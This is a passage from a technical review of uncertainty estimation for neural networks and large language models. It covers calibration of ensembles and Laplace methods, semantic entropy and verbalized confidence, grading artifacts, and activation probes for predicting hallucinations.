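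The ranking looked similar in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* by Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026). They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean images, the most strongly distorted images, and photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They also tested BatchEnsemble, a less resource-intensive design in which all members share one set of weights and each rescales it slightly. In the last column, AUROC is the chance that a house number gets a higher uncertainty than an ordinary test image.

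| Method | Accuracy, clean → distorted | ECE, clean → distorted | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% → 55.8% | 0.034 → 0.323 | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% → 57.8% | 0.021 → 0.251 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% → 57.5% | 0.007 → 0.206 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% → 54.7% | 0.032 → 0.308 | 0.888 |

The deep ensemble was best calibrated on both clean and distorted images, but its ECE was about 30 times higher on the distorted ones. BatchEnsemble hardly differed from a single network. In a smaller experiment, its members had nearly identical weights and almost never disagreed. Zamyatin and colleagues note that its inventors reported better results with larger networks and longer training. The type of data may also matter, since in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), BatchEnsemble beat deep ensembles on every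 uncertainty measure on a shifted version of Adult, a table of census records.

### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty separate

The entropy formula always produces an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate, but the two may not measure different things. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which the two estimates from an ensemble trained on ImageNet were almost perfectly correlated. The two were also about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images and at predicting disagreement among human labellers.

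Testing uncertainty estimates directly requires knowing the true uncertainty. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that existing datasets do not record how much of the variation in their outcomes is noise. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated new outcomes from known random functions with known noise. They could then calculate which functions remained plausible after training, and how much worse a model's prediction was expected to be than the best possible one. They took this expected difference as the true epistemic uncertainty. They tested 17 methods on 312 regression tasks, which varied in the type of function, the noise and the gaps in the training data.

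Aleatoric estimates were more accurate than epistemic ones, with rank correlations with the truth of 0.42 to 0.86 across methods, compared with 0.16 to 0.69. An evidential network was one of the two worst methods. The two best both used Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. One of them was a neural network with a Gaussian process as its last layer and a constraint called spectral normalization, which keeps the network's internal representations of dissimilar inputs apart. Adding this constraint to four other single-network methods raised their correlations by about 0.10, but it did not help ensembles or dropout.

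Every method tracked the spread of plausible functions better than it tracked the expected shortfall. The spread leaves out errors from the model itself, such as the mistake that all copies of a network make when the network is too simple for the data.

The two estimates should correlate somewhat, because noisy regions are also harder to learn. In these tasks, the true noise and the true spread had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The deep ensemble's two estimates had a correlation of 0.36, so by this standard they were not too closely linked. That is much lower than the near-perfect correlation on ImageNet. One possible reason for the difference is that a regression network has a separate output for noise, while a classifier's probabilities feed both terms of the entropy formula.

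Wizgall and colleagues also show why detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute for testing estimates of epistemic uncertainty directly. They trained models on white wines and used epistemic uncertainty to pick out red ones. Red wines are so different chemically that a simple distance measure reached an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.979 for the best Gaussian process methods and 0.968 for the deep ensemble. When they compared only wines at similar distances from the training data, the deep ensemble came first with 0.666, and the two methods that had estimated epistemic uncertainty best fell to about 0.54.

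Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may be easier to separate if the model has a different source of information for each. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) measured epistemic uncertainty by disagreement within an ensemble and aleatoric uncertainty by a separately trained estimate of ambiguity. Ensemble disagreement was related to the model's errors, while the ambiguity estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. However, the ambiguity estimate matched human disagreement only on datasets that recorded such disagreement.

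### Uncertainty in a trained network's weights

In October 2026, Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, proposed a cheaper Laplace approximation that ignores nearly all the directions in which the weights could vary. For regression, it works as follows:

1. Starting from the trained weights, find the few directions in which the average training loss curves most. An iterative algorithm does this without building the full table of weight pairs.
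2. Give each direction the variance $1/(\beta\lambda + 1/\sigma_0^2)$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance and $\beta$ sets how much the data counts.
3. Change the weights at random along these directions, run the network each time, and take a 90% interval from the outputs.
4. Add directions until the intervals contain at least 90% of a held-out set of observations.

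The main finding is that Edeling and Coveney leave the number of training examples out of $\beta$, which the standard Bayesian choice sets to that number divided by the noise variance. If the noise variance is 0.01 and both the curvature and the prior variance are 1, their rule gives a variance of about 0.01 for any amount of data, while the standard rule gives 0.00001 with 1,000 examples.

They tested the method on three networks. The first had 2,701 weights and learned an artificial curve from 50 points. It reached the coverage target with two directions under their rule and 31 under the standard rule. The second had about a million weights and predicted the strength of concrete. Three directions were enough under their rule, while the standard rule with 50 directions covered only about 60% of the observations.

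The design of these comparisons favours the new rule. The intervals reflect only the spread in the weights, but the held-out observations also contain measurement noise. With plenty of data, a standard Bayesian interval for the underlying curve should be narrow and miss many noisy observations, so low coverage does not show that it is wrong. Edeling and Coveney accept that Bayesian updating is expected to narrow intervals in this way. They also measured coverage on the same observations they had used to choose the number of directions, which makes it a weak test.

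The third network had about 1.6 million weights and generated chemical formulas one symbol at a time. Of 10,000 formulas from the unmodified network, 8,692 were valid. Random changes to the weights under the new rule reduced the number of valid formulas to 6,863 with one direction and 4,435 with three. This experiment measured how sensitive the network was to such changes and did not test whether its confidence improved.

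The preprint does not compare the method with ensembles or dropout, or test it under distribution shift, and it leaves large language models to future work. The science writer Roger Highfield, who has written with Coveney, explains the work for general readers in *How Science Works* (2026). He cautions that the method does not make AI generally trustworthy and that nobody has yet shown it can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

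### Bayesian methods and cheaper alternatives

Interest in Bayesian methods for large models goes well beyond this preprint. Papamarkou and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, argue that the field's focus on accuracy has led it to neglect uncertainty, continual learning and scientific data, where Bayesian methods have advantages. The usual objection is the amount of computation these methods require. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, describe existing Bayesian methods as either computationally light or reliable, but not both.

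Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, reply that this is out of date. They favour sampling, which draws many complete sets of weights from the posterior without assuming that it is bell-shaped. They say that sampling from a good starting point now takes about as long as ordinary training, where it once took 10 or 100 times longer. On a small regression task, an ensemble needed 35 networks and more computing time to match one sampling run. In another experiment, researchers sampled 218 million of the 8 billion parameters in Llama 3, a language model. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs rose from 0.80 with ordinary training to 0.95, but the model's loss on English text got slightly worse, from 4.20 to 4.40. Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that most uses of sampling still involve only millions of parameters, and that storing and running many versions of a network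 remains a problem.

Another way to save computation is to treat only the weights added in fine-tuning as uncertain. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) does this for language models. Training takes 1.23 times as long as ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and needs almost no extra memory, whereas an ensemble needs about three times as much. Predictions that include uncertainty still take more computation because the model has to run several times.

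The opposing view is that a single well-calibrated network is good enough. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) compared ten established methods with a network that matches each image to a learned prototype of its class and then applies temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, this network had an ECE of 0.010, while the others ranged from 0.044 to 0.102. However, the ten methods included temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues had used to bring the ECE of five different networks below 0.01 on the same dataset. The established methods may therefore have performed unusually badly in this comparison, which also did not include a deep ensemble.

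Those five networks are better evidence for simple baselines. After temperature scaling, their ECE on clean images was between 0.003 and 0.009, close to the 0.007 of the deep ensemble that Zamyatin and colleagues tested, although the two experiments used different networks. Zamyatin and colleagues' single network, without temperature scaling, had an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.893 for detecting house numbers, compared with 0.924 for the ensemble. Sommer and Rügamer's main results compare sampling with ensembles, averaged weights and ordinary training, but not with a temperature-scaled network, so they do not show whether sampling is worth the extra computation. On data like the training data, temperature scaling might close much of the gap in calibration with very little computation. It is less likely to do so under distribution shift, because one fixed temperature cannot adjust to each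 input.

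## Comparisons of methods for language models

A language model makes a prediction for every token it writes, rather than one per input as a classifier does, but users want to know whether its whole answer, or a single claim within it, is true. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) explain in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* why this makes confidence harder to estimate. A method must combine many token probabilities into one score, and those probabilities also reflect choices that have no bearing on truth, such as how to phrase a fact or which of several true facts to mention. Each token also depends on earlier ones, so a false claim near the start of an answer can lead to others later.

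### Token likelihood

The score that takes the least compute is the probability of the exact answer. It is the product of the token probabilities, so it falls as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer scores 0.59 and a 20-token answer scores 0.12. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.9 for both. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this kind of correction has worked in some experiments but has little theoretical justification. The geometric mean can also hide a single doubtful word. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the last one, a year, has 0.3, the mean is still 0.93.

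Vashurin and colleagues used the open-source library LM-Polygraph to compare methods on eleven datasets covering question answering, translation, summarization and fact-checking. They report that likelihood scores often perform about as well as methods that need far more computation. But many commercial services don't provide token probabilities, so their users need methods that work from the text alone.

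### Verbalized confidence

The simplest such method is to ask the model how confident it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested this on ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and an open Llama model, all since superseded. For comparison, they sampled ten answers and used the share that gave the most common answer as the measure of confidence. The table gives GPT-4's ECE.

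| Test | Share of ten samples | One guess with a probability | Four guesses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Asking for several guesses helped most on the two harder tests. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. The method improved discrimination on TruthfulQA, where the area under the curve of accuracy against answer rate rose from 0.462 for the sampled share to 0.619 for the four guesses. On SciQ the area was 0.820 for the sampled share and 0.815 for the four guesses, so there the prompt mostly corrected the values of the scores. Asking the models to reason before answering did not improve calibration.

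### Agreement and semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which also groups sampled answers by meaning but computes the entropy over all the groups instead of taking the largest group's share. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Implementations usually check this with a second language model. A group's probability is the total probability of its answers or, without access to token probabilities, its share of the samples.

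Suppose ten samples fall into three meanings, with six, three and one answers. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with one meaning would give 0, and ten different meanings 2.30. The share of the largest group, 0.6, would stay the same if the other four answers all had different meanings, but the entropy would rise to 1.23.

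Other methods compare answers in pairs instead of grouping them. In the example, 46 of the 100 ordered pairs match, counting each answer paired with itself, so the average agreement is 0.46. Pairwise scores can also give partial credit, which helps when answers differ only in detail. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service had launched, some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so a correct answer received a high entropy.

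Vashurin and colleagues convert uncertainty scores such as entropy, which are not probabilities, into confidence scores. They sort held-out answers into bins of similar uncertainty, and a new answer's confidence is the average quality of the answers in its bin. For example, if 70% of the held-out answers with entropy near 0.90 were right, a new answer with that entropy would get a confidence of 0.7.

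Semantic entropy fails when a model keeps making the same error. If a model has learned a popular misconception and repeats it in all ten samples, the answers form one group and the entropy is zero, just as it is for a correct answer repeated every time. Taking more samples helps only if the model sometimes gives an answer with a different meaning. A meaning with a 10% chance of appearing in each sample is missing from a set of ten about 35% of the time.

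For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call confabulations, errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their study, published in *Nature*, tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a probe trained on the models' activations. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. The researchers withheld the background passages that came with some questions because the models made too few errors when given them.

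### Head-to-head comparisons

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that use only a model's text. They tested the methods on two small open Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Each model answered 500 questions from each of three open-ended tests: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and CoQA (questions asked in a conversation). Methods based on repeated sampling used five samples. The table shows averages over the four models and three tests.

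| Method | Cost | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a stated confidence | One response | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Probabilities for several candidate answers | One response | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| The same, averaged over samples | Five responses | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Semantic entropy | Five samples and the answer | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Pairwise agreement | Five samples and the answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| SteerConf | Several differently worded prompts | 0.83 | 0.16 |
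| Discussion among agents | Ten agents | 0.79 | 0.16 |

A single response did about as well as semantic entropy when the prompt asked the model to divide its probability among several answers and "none of the above". Averaging the probabilities from five such responses gave the best calibration. SteerConf repeats the question with prompts that encourage more or less caution, and lowers the confidence if the answers or stated confidences differ. It matched the best AUROC but was less well calibrated. Discussion among ten agents was no better than these methods, which use less compute. Wang and Zhang suggest that agents with a minority answer switched too readily to the majority answer, even when it was wrong.

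The ECE figures are less comparable than the AUROC figures because stated confidence is already a probability, while entropy and agreement scores must be converted to probabilities. The researchers tuned this conversion on 50 extra questions.

No method was best in every case. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, and its single stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.01. Averaging over five samples raised the ECE to 0.11, because occasional inconsistent answers lowered the confidence of answers that were nearly always right. SteerConf's ECE was 0.44, probably because GPT-5-mini responded too strongly to the prompt for extreme caution. The AUROC figures for this case are imprecise because they are based on only about 22 wrong answers.

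Sampling adds considerable computation. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models that take images as well as text, reports that verbalized confidence takes as much computation as one ordinary response, while semantic entropy with ten samples takes 11 times as much. In Wang and Zhang's tests, more samples generally improved the AUROC of agreement methods but had no consistent effect on verbalized confidence.

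Rankings also change with the task. Ou and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, without letting it write out its reasoning. On TriviaQA, average token likelihood had an AUROC of 0.71, semantic entropy 0.70 and verbalized confidence 0.58. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the order reversed, with verbalized confidence at 0.55, semantic entropy at 0.46 and average token likelihood at 0.39. The GSM8K figures are weak evidence about the methods, because under most methods about 98% of the model's answers were wrong, leaving very few right answers to compare. Two methods based on pairwise agreement ranked first on average across four small models, three tests and seven measures, followed by the plain probability of the answer.

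*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) examines how the source of uncertainty affects 16 methods. On an initial set of questions for Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.807. Semantic density, which scores an answer by how many probable samples are close to it in meaning, reached 0.872. After the researchers introduced another source of uncertainty, semantic density fell to 0.763 while semantic entropy rose to 0.813. A ranking of methods on one kind of question may therefore not apply to a product whose users ask other kinds.

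### Answer length and unreliable grading

All these scores depend on deciding which answers are right, and automatic graders make mistakes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of these mistakes depends on whether they are related to the confidence scores.

Grading mistakes that are unrelated to the uncertainty scores move every method's measured AUROC towards 0.5, the value expected by chance, but they don't change the order of the methods. For example, if 90% of the answers graded right are truly right and 90% of those graded wrong are truly wrong, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.74, and one with 0.70 appears to have 0.66.

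Grading mistakes can change how uncertainty methods rank if the mistakes are correlated with the methods' scores. Many studies have graded answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, in the same order. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so its combined score is 0.29. This is below the usual cutoff of 0.5, so the grader marks the correct answer as wrong. The answer's token likelihood is also low because the answer is long. Likelihood therefore appears to detect an error that the model did not make.

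Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of grading answers across four models, four datasets and eight uncertainty estimation methods. Answer length was a competitive confidence score when the grader measured word overlap or similarity between embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning), but it ranked last when a language model did the grading. The researchers also had people check 450 answers, and the language-model graders agreed with them best. The length effect may explain why an earlier comparison using LM-Polygraph in 2023 ranked plain sequence probability so highly.

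Language-model graders bring other risks. If the same model grades the answers and estimates the confidence, its grades and estimates may share mistakes. Santilli and colleagues also raise the possibility that a grader favours a style of writing that goes with high stated confidence. They recommend checking any language-model grader against human judgements before using it on a new task. Wang and Zhang's comparison used GPT-5.1 as the grader, which is closely related to the tested GPT-5-mini, but the grader had a reference answer for each question, which should limit the problem.

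### Long answers and written reasoning

A biography may contain 20 true claims and two false ones, and a single score for the whole text does not show which claims to check. Sampling the text again is not enough, because a new version may leave out the claim being checked. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each text into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question, calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged the entropy over the questions.

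One test of semantic entropy used 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than asking the model directly whether each claim was true. But when the system could reject more than 20% of the claims, a more elaborate version of the direct question gave slightly better accuracy on the rest. The test was small, and semantic entropy requires generating several extra answers for every claim.

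The benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues includes claim-conditioned probability, which needs token probabilities but takes less compute than methods that rely on repeated sampling. It checks whether the model's alternatives for each word would change the meaning. A claim is uncertain if the model split its probability between "1956" and "1958", but not if the split was between "film" and "movie".

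Verbalized confidence may work poorly for long answers. On a test with long answers about images, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* found that it was near chance at separating good answers from bad ones, averaged over three runs of each of 12 models. Sampling methods did best, and having the model check its own answer was an alternative that needed less compute.

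Models that write out their reasoning produce more text to analyse, but comparing it step by step has not worked well. One such method in Wang and Zhang's comparison had an average AUROC of 0.70 and an ECE of 0.28, both worse than asking the model how confident it is. Two chains of reasoning can reach the same correct answer through different steps, and the method counts those differences as uncertainty.

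Stronger models may also seem better at judging their own confidence than they are. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.06 over the three open-ended tests, compared with 0.43 for the smallest Qwen3 model. But GPT-5-mini got 82% of the questions right and the Qwen3 model 52%, so if both had reported 95% confidence for every answer, their ECEs would have been about 0.13 and 0.43. Higher accuracy alone could therefore account for most of the difference.

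### Agents and follow-up questions

An agent is a system in which a language model takes a series of steps, such as searching the web, running code or asking the user a question. Errors can accumulate over these steps. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of success and any failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing the task is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Such an agent would fail most of its tasks even if its confidence at every step were perfectly calibrated.

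This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never repairs a mistake. If failures tend to occur in the same runs, or the agent catches some of them, the true chance of success is higher. Confidence in the individual steps is therefore not enough to estimate confidence in the whole task. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2024) lists uncertainty over several rounds of interaction as an open problem.

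A later survey, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), describes systems, including agents, that use uncertainty to decide how much computation to spend on a problem, when to correct themselves, and when to use a tool or look for more information.

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic does not suit language model agents. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. The question alone does not determine the answer, however much the agent knows, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the agent can ask which country the user means, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. If the user does not know, or the agent stops asking, it becomes aleatoric again. Kirchhof and colleagues draw on earlier engineering work that concluded that the two labels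 only indicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

Such missing details are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study that found ambiguity in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google searches. The agent may not even know which task the user has in mind. Kirchhof and colleagues call for research on how to detect these gaps, choose follow-up questions, and explain which answers remain possible and what information would decide between them.

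They also accept several objections. The terms remain useful during training, for example in choosing which examples to label. An agent could learn from past conversations which questions to ask in standard situations, such as filling in a customer service form. A number is also more practical than an explanation when the recipient is another program, which can compare it with a threshold.

The argument is conceptual and is stronger against fixed labels than against measurement, because an agent can still estimate how much asking a question or searching the web would reduce its chance of error. This is consistent with the decision-based approach of Bickford Smith and colleagues.

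## Predicting errors from a model's internal activations

The estimates in the previous section come from a model's output, either its words or its token probabilities. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's activations instead. These are the numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token (4,096 per layer in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model). If the activations differ between questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong, a probe can learn the difference and predict errors without the model generating more text.

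### How to build a linear probe

A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations. Building one takes four steps:

1. Have the model answer many questions, and save the activations of one layer at a fixed point, such as the last token of each question.
2. Label each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer.
3. Fit one weight per activation, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones.
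4. Test the probe on questions that played no part in fitting the weights or choosing the layer.

A simple way to fit the weights is to subtract the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 2) for wrong ones. The weights are then (2, −1), and the midpoint between the averages is (2, 1.5). A new question with activations (4, 1) differs from the midpoint by (2, −0.5), so its score is 2 × 2 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 4.5. The positive score predicts a right answer. Logistic regression, another common way to fit the weights, also turns the score into a probability.

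A successful probe shows that the activations contain information related to correctness. Aiersilan (2026) points out in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* that the network does not necessarily use that information. For example, a probe may detect that a question is about an obscure town, which makes an error likely, even if the model's answer does not depend on how obscure the town is. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

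Detecting a cause of errors may not help predict them. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) corrupted the context of multi-step arithmetic problems whose steps depend on one another. Probes detected the corruption almost perfectly but did not help predict whether the final answer was right.

### Predictions before the answer

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe can predict, before a model writes anything, whether its answer will be correct. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 70B, all since superseded. They fitted each probe to the difference in averages on TriviaQA, then tested it on other kinds of questions. For comparison, they asked each model for its confidence and trained a classifier on the question text alone. The table gives AUROC averaged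 over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Question-text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same source as training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

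On TriviaQA, a classifier that saw only the question text did slightly better than the probe, so the probe's score there could come largely from recognising hard questions. The results on cities and arithmetic are better evidence that the activations add information, because the text classifier did much worse on them. All methods were close to chance on GSM8K. Some individual results also differed from the averages. On simple arithmetic, for example, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the probe.

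A pre-registered study from October 2026 also found that the wording of a question explains much of what probes detect in early layers. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes on five small Qwen2.5 models to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, most probes became informative within the first two layers. But at the layer where each probe first became informative, a classifier using only the question's words did at least as well in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set. At their best layers, the probes beat that classifier in all 11, although the researchers picked those layers on the same data they used for scoring.

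In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) predicted errors from activations at the model's first output token. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees, rather than linear probes. Across six models, raw activations gave an average AUROC of 0.68 on TriviaQA and 0.70 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They also tried the logit lens, an interpretability tool that applies the model's final output step to earlier layers to show which token scores highest at each layer. Features from the logit lens, such as the entropy at each layer, raised the averages to 0.81 and 0.80. The confidence that the models stated after answering reached only 0.64 and 0.57.

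### Probes trained on semantic entropy

Correctness labels require reference answers, which many applications lack. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided using these labels by training probes to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low. They calculated the entropy from ten sampled answers per training question. A trained probe needs only one answer, or even just the question.

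The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a background passage with each question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data contained no such passages. Some of the highest scores were on a dataset with many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy, so recognising the question format was enough to score well.

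These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions came from the training datasets. On new datasets, their AUROC was on average 2 to 10 percentage points higher than that of the correctness-trained probes, depending on the model. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either type of probe.

In a later study, however, correctness probes transferred better than semantic entropy probes. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) tested a probe that combines all layers on 20 pairs of training and test datasets. The probe's AUROC was 15% to 45% higher than that of semantic entropy probes, but only 1% to 6% higher than that of an ordinary correctness probe on the last layer.

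### Invented names in long answers

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a probe that scores every token of a long answer as the model writes it, to detect invented "entities" such as names, dates and citations. To get training labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity in about 25,000 responses. They also trained a version with LoRA, which adds small trainable parts to the model. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column shows the best result among token entropy, perplexity (a measure based on token likelihood) and semantic entropy.

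| Test | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA | Best output-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| HealthBench (medical answers, not in training) | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| MATH (mathematics, not in training) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy scored 0.94 on TriviaQA, higher than the linear probe's 0.92. The advantage of probes was clearest on long answers.

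Errors in the labels limit how much these figures can show. A human checker agreed with the labels for 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. On long factual answers, the linear probe caught 65% of invented entities and the probe with LoRA caught 72%, with the threshold set to flag 10% of real ones. In a test where the model abstained when the probe's score was high, reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical for real products.

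Their probes also worked on text written by other models, with an AUROC typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of that on their own model's text. Much of the signal therefore comes from how a model processes a statement, regardless of which model wrote it. *Grounding Probes* (2026) relies on this by passing text through a separate "observer" model and probing that model's activations.

### Near-random results on new data

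Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They used RAGTruth, a dataset of responses that should be based on a supplied text. Its tasks are question answering, summarization and data-to-text, in which the model describes structured data. Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text responses but in only about half of the others. A rule that flags every data-to-text response therefore does well on the whole dataset without checking any response for errors.

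The researchers compared this rule with several detectors. ReDeEP uses findings about which parts of a network copy information from the supplied text. The sparse autoencoder re-expresses activations as features meant to be easier to interpret. The table shows AUROC for Llama-2 7B. For the last column, the researchers trained or tuned the detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages.

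| Detector | RAGTruth, tasks pooled | RAGTruth, average of tasks | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all data-to-text responses | 0.71 | 0.50 | – |
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The more complex detectors did not consistently beat the linear probe, and all four were close to chance on SQuAD. Other studies have since found similar failures. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on individual neurons associated with hallucination, and their AUROC fell from 0.783 when tested in the same field of knowledge to 0.563 when tested in a different one. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), neither a linear probe nor a more elaborate one transferred reliably from two training datasets to a third.

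### Why the results disagree

About half of the linear probe's fall from 0.80 to 0.51 came from pooling tasks with different hallucination rates. The probe scored only 0.66 within the average task, so the drop from 0.66 to 0.51 is the fair measure of its failure to transfer.

The training data also differed. RAGTruth has only three tasks, while TriviaQA covers many topics and Obeso and colleagues wrote prompts for a wide range of fields. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on their narrower datasets, most of the probes' weights had little in common, which suggests that each probe had learned cues specific to its dataset. Probes trained on TriviaQA transferred best. The successful transfers also involved the same type of error in training and testing. Medical answers and general factual answers can both contain invented names, and both were labelled with the same procedure.

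The probes also read the activations at different times. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe read them before the model answered and performed near chance on school mathematics. Obeso and colleagues' probe reached 0.86 on mathematics, but it could use the whole written solution, where a mistake may already be visible.

The highest scores come from experiments in which the model does not write the answers. Aiersilan paired each question with a true and a false answer from a benchmark and had the model read them. Linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 on three models, while methods based on sampling never exceeded 0.54. Sampling cannot work in this design because the samples depend only on the question, which is the same for both answers. The probes' scores measure how well they distinguish true statements from false ones, which is a different task from predicting a model's own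 mistakes.

These differences do not explain all the results. *Grounding Probes* also trained on RAGTruth, yet it reports an average AUROC of 0.859 across the tasks and 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval, which was not in its training data. HaluEval may be an easy test, since probes that Aiersilan trained on it scored above 0.99. Suresh and colleagues trained a probe on trivia and tested it on questions about cities, where it scored about 0.57. In a similar earlier test by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, probes scored 0.73 to 0.88. Suresh's team used an older Llama model, read the activations at the end of the answer and graded answers by word overlap. No experiment has separated the effects of these choices.

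### Probes compared with output-based estimates

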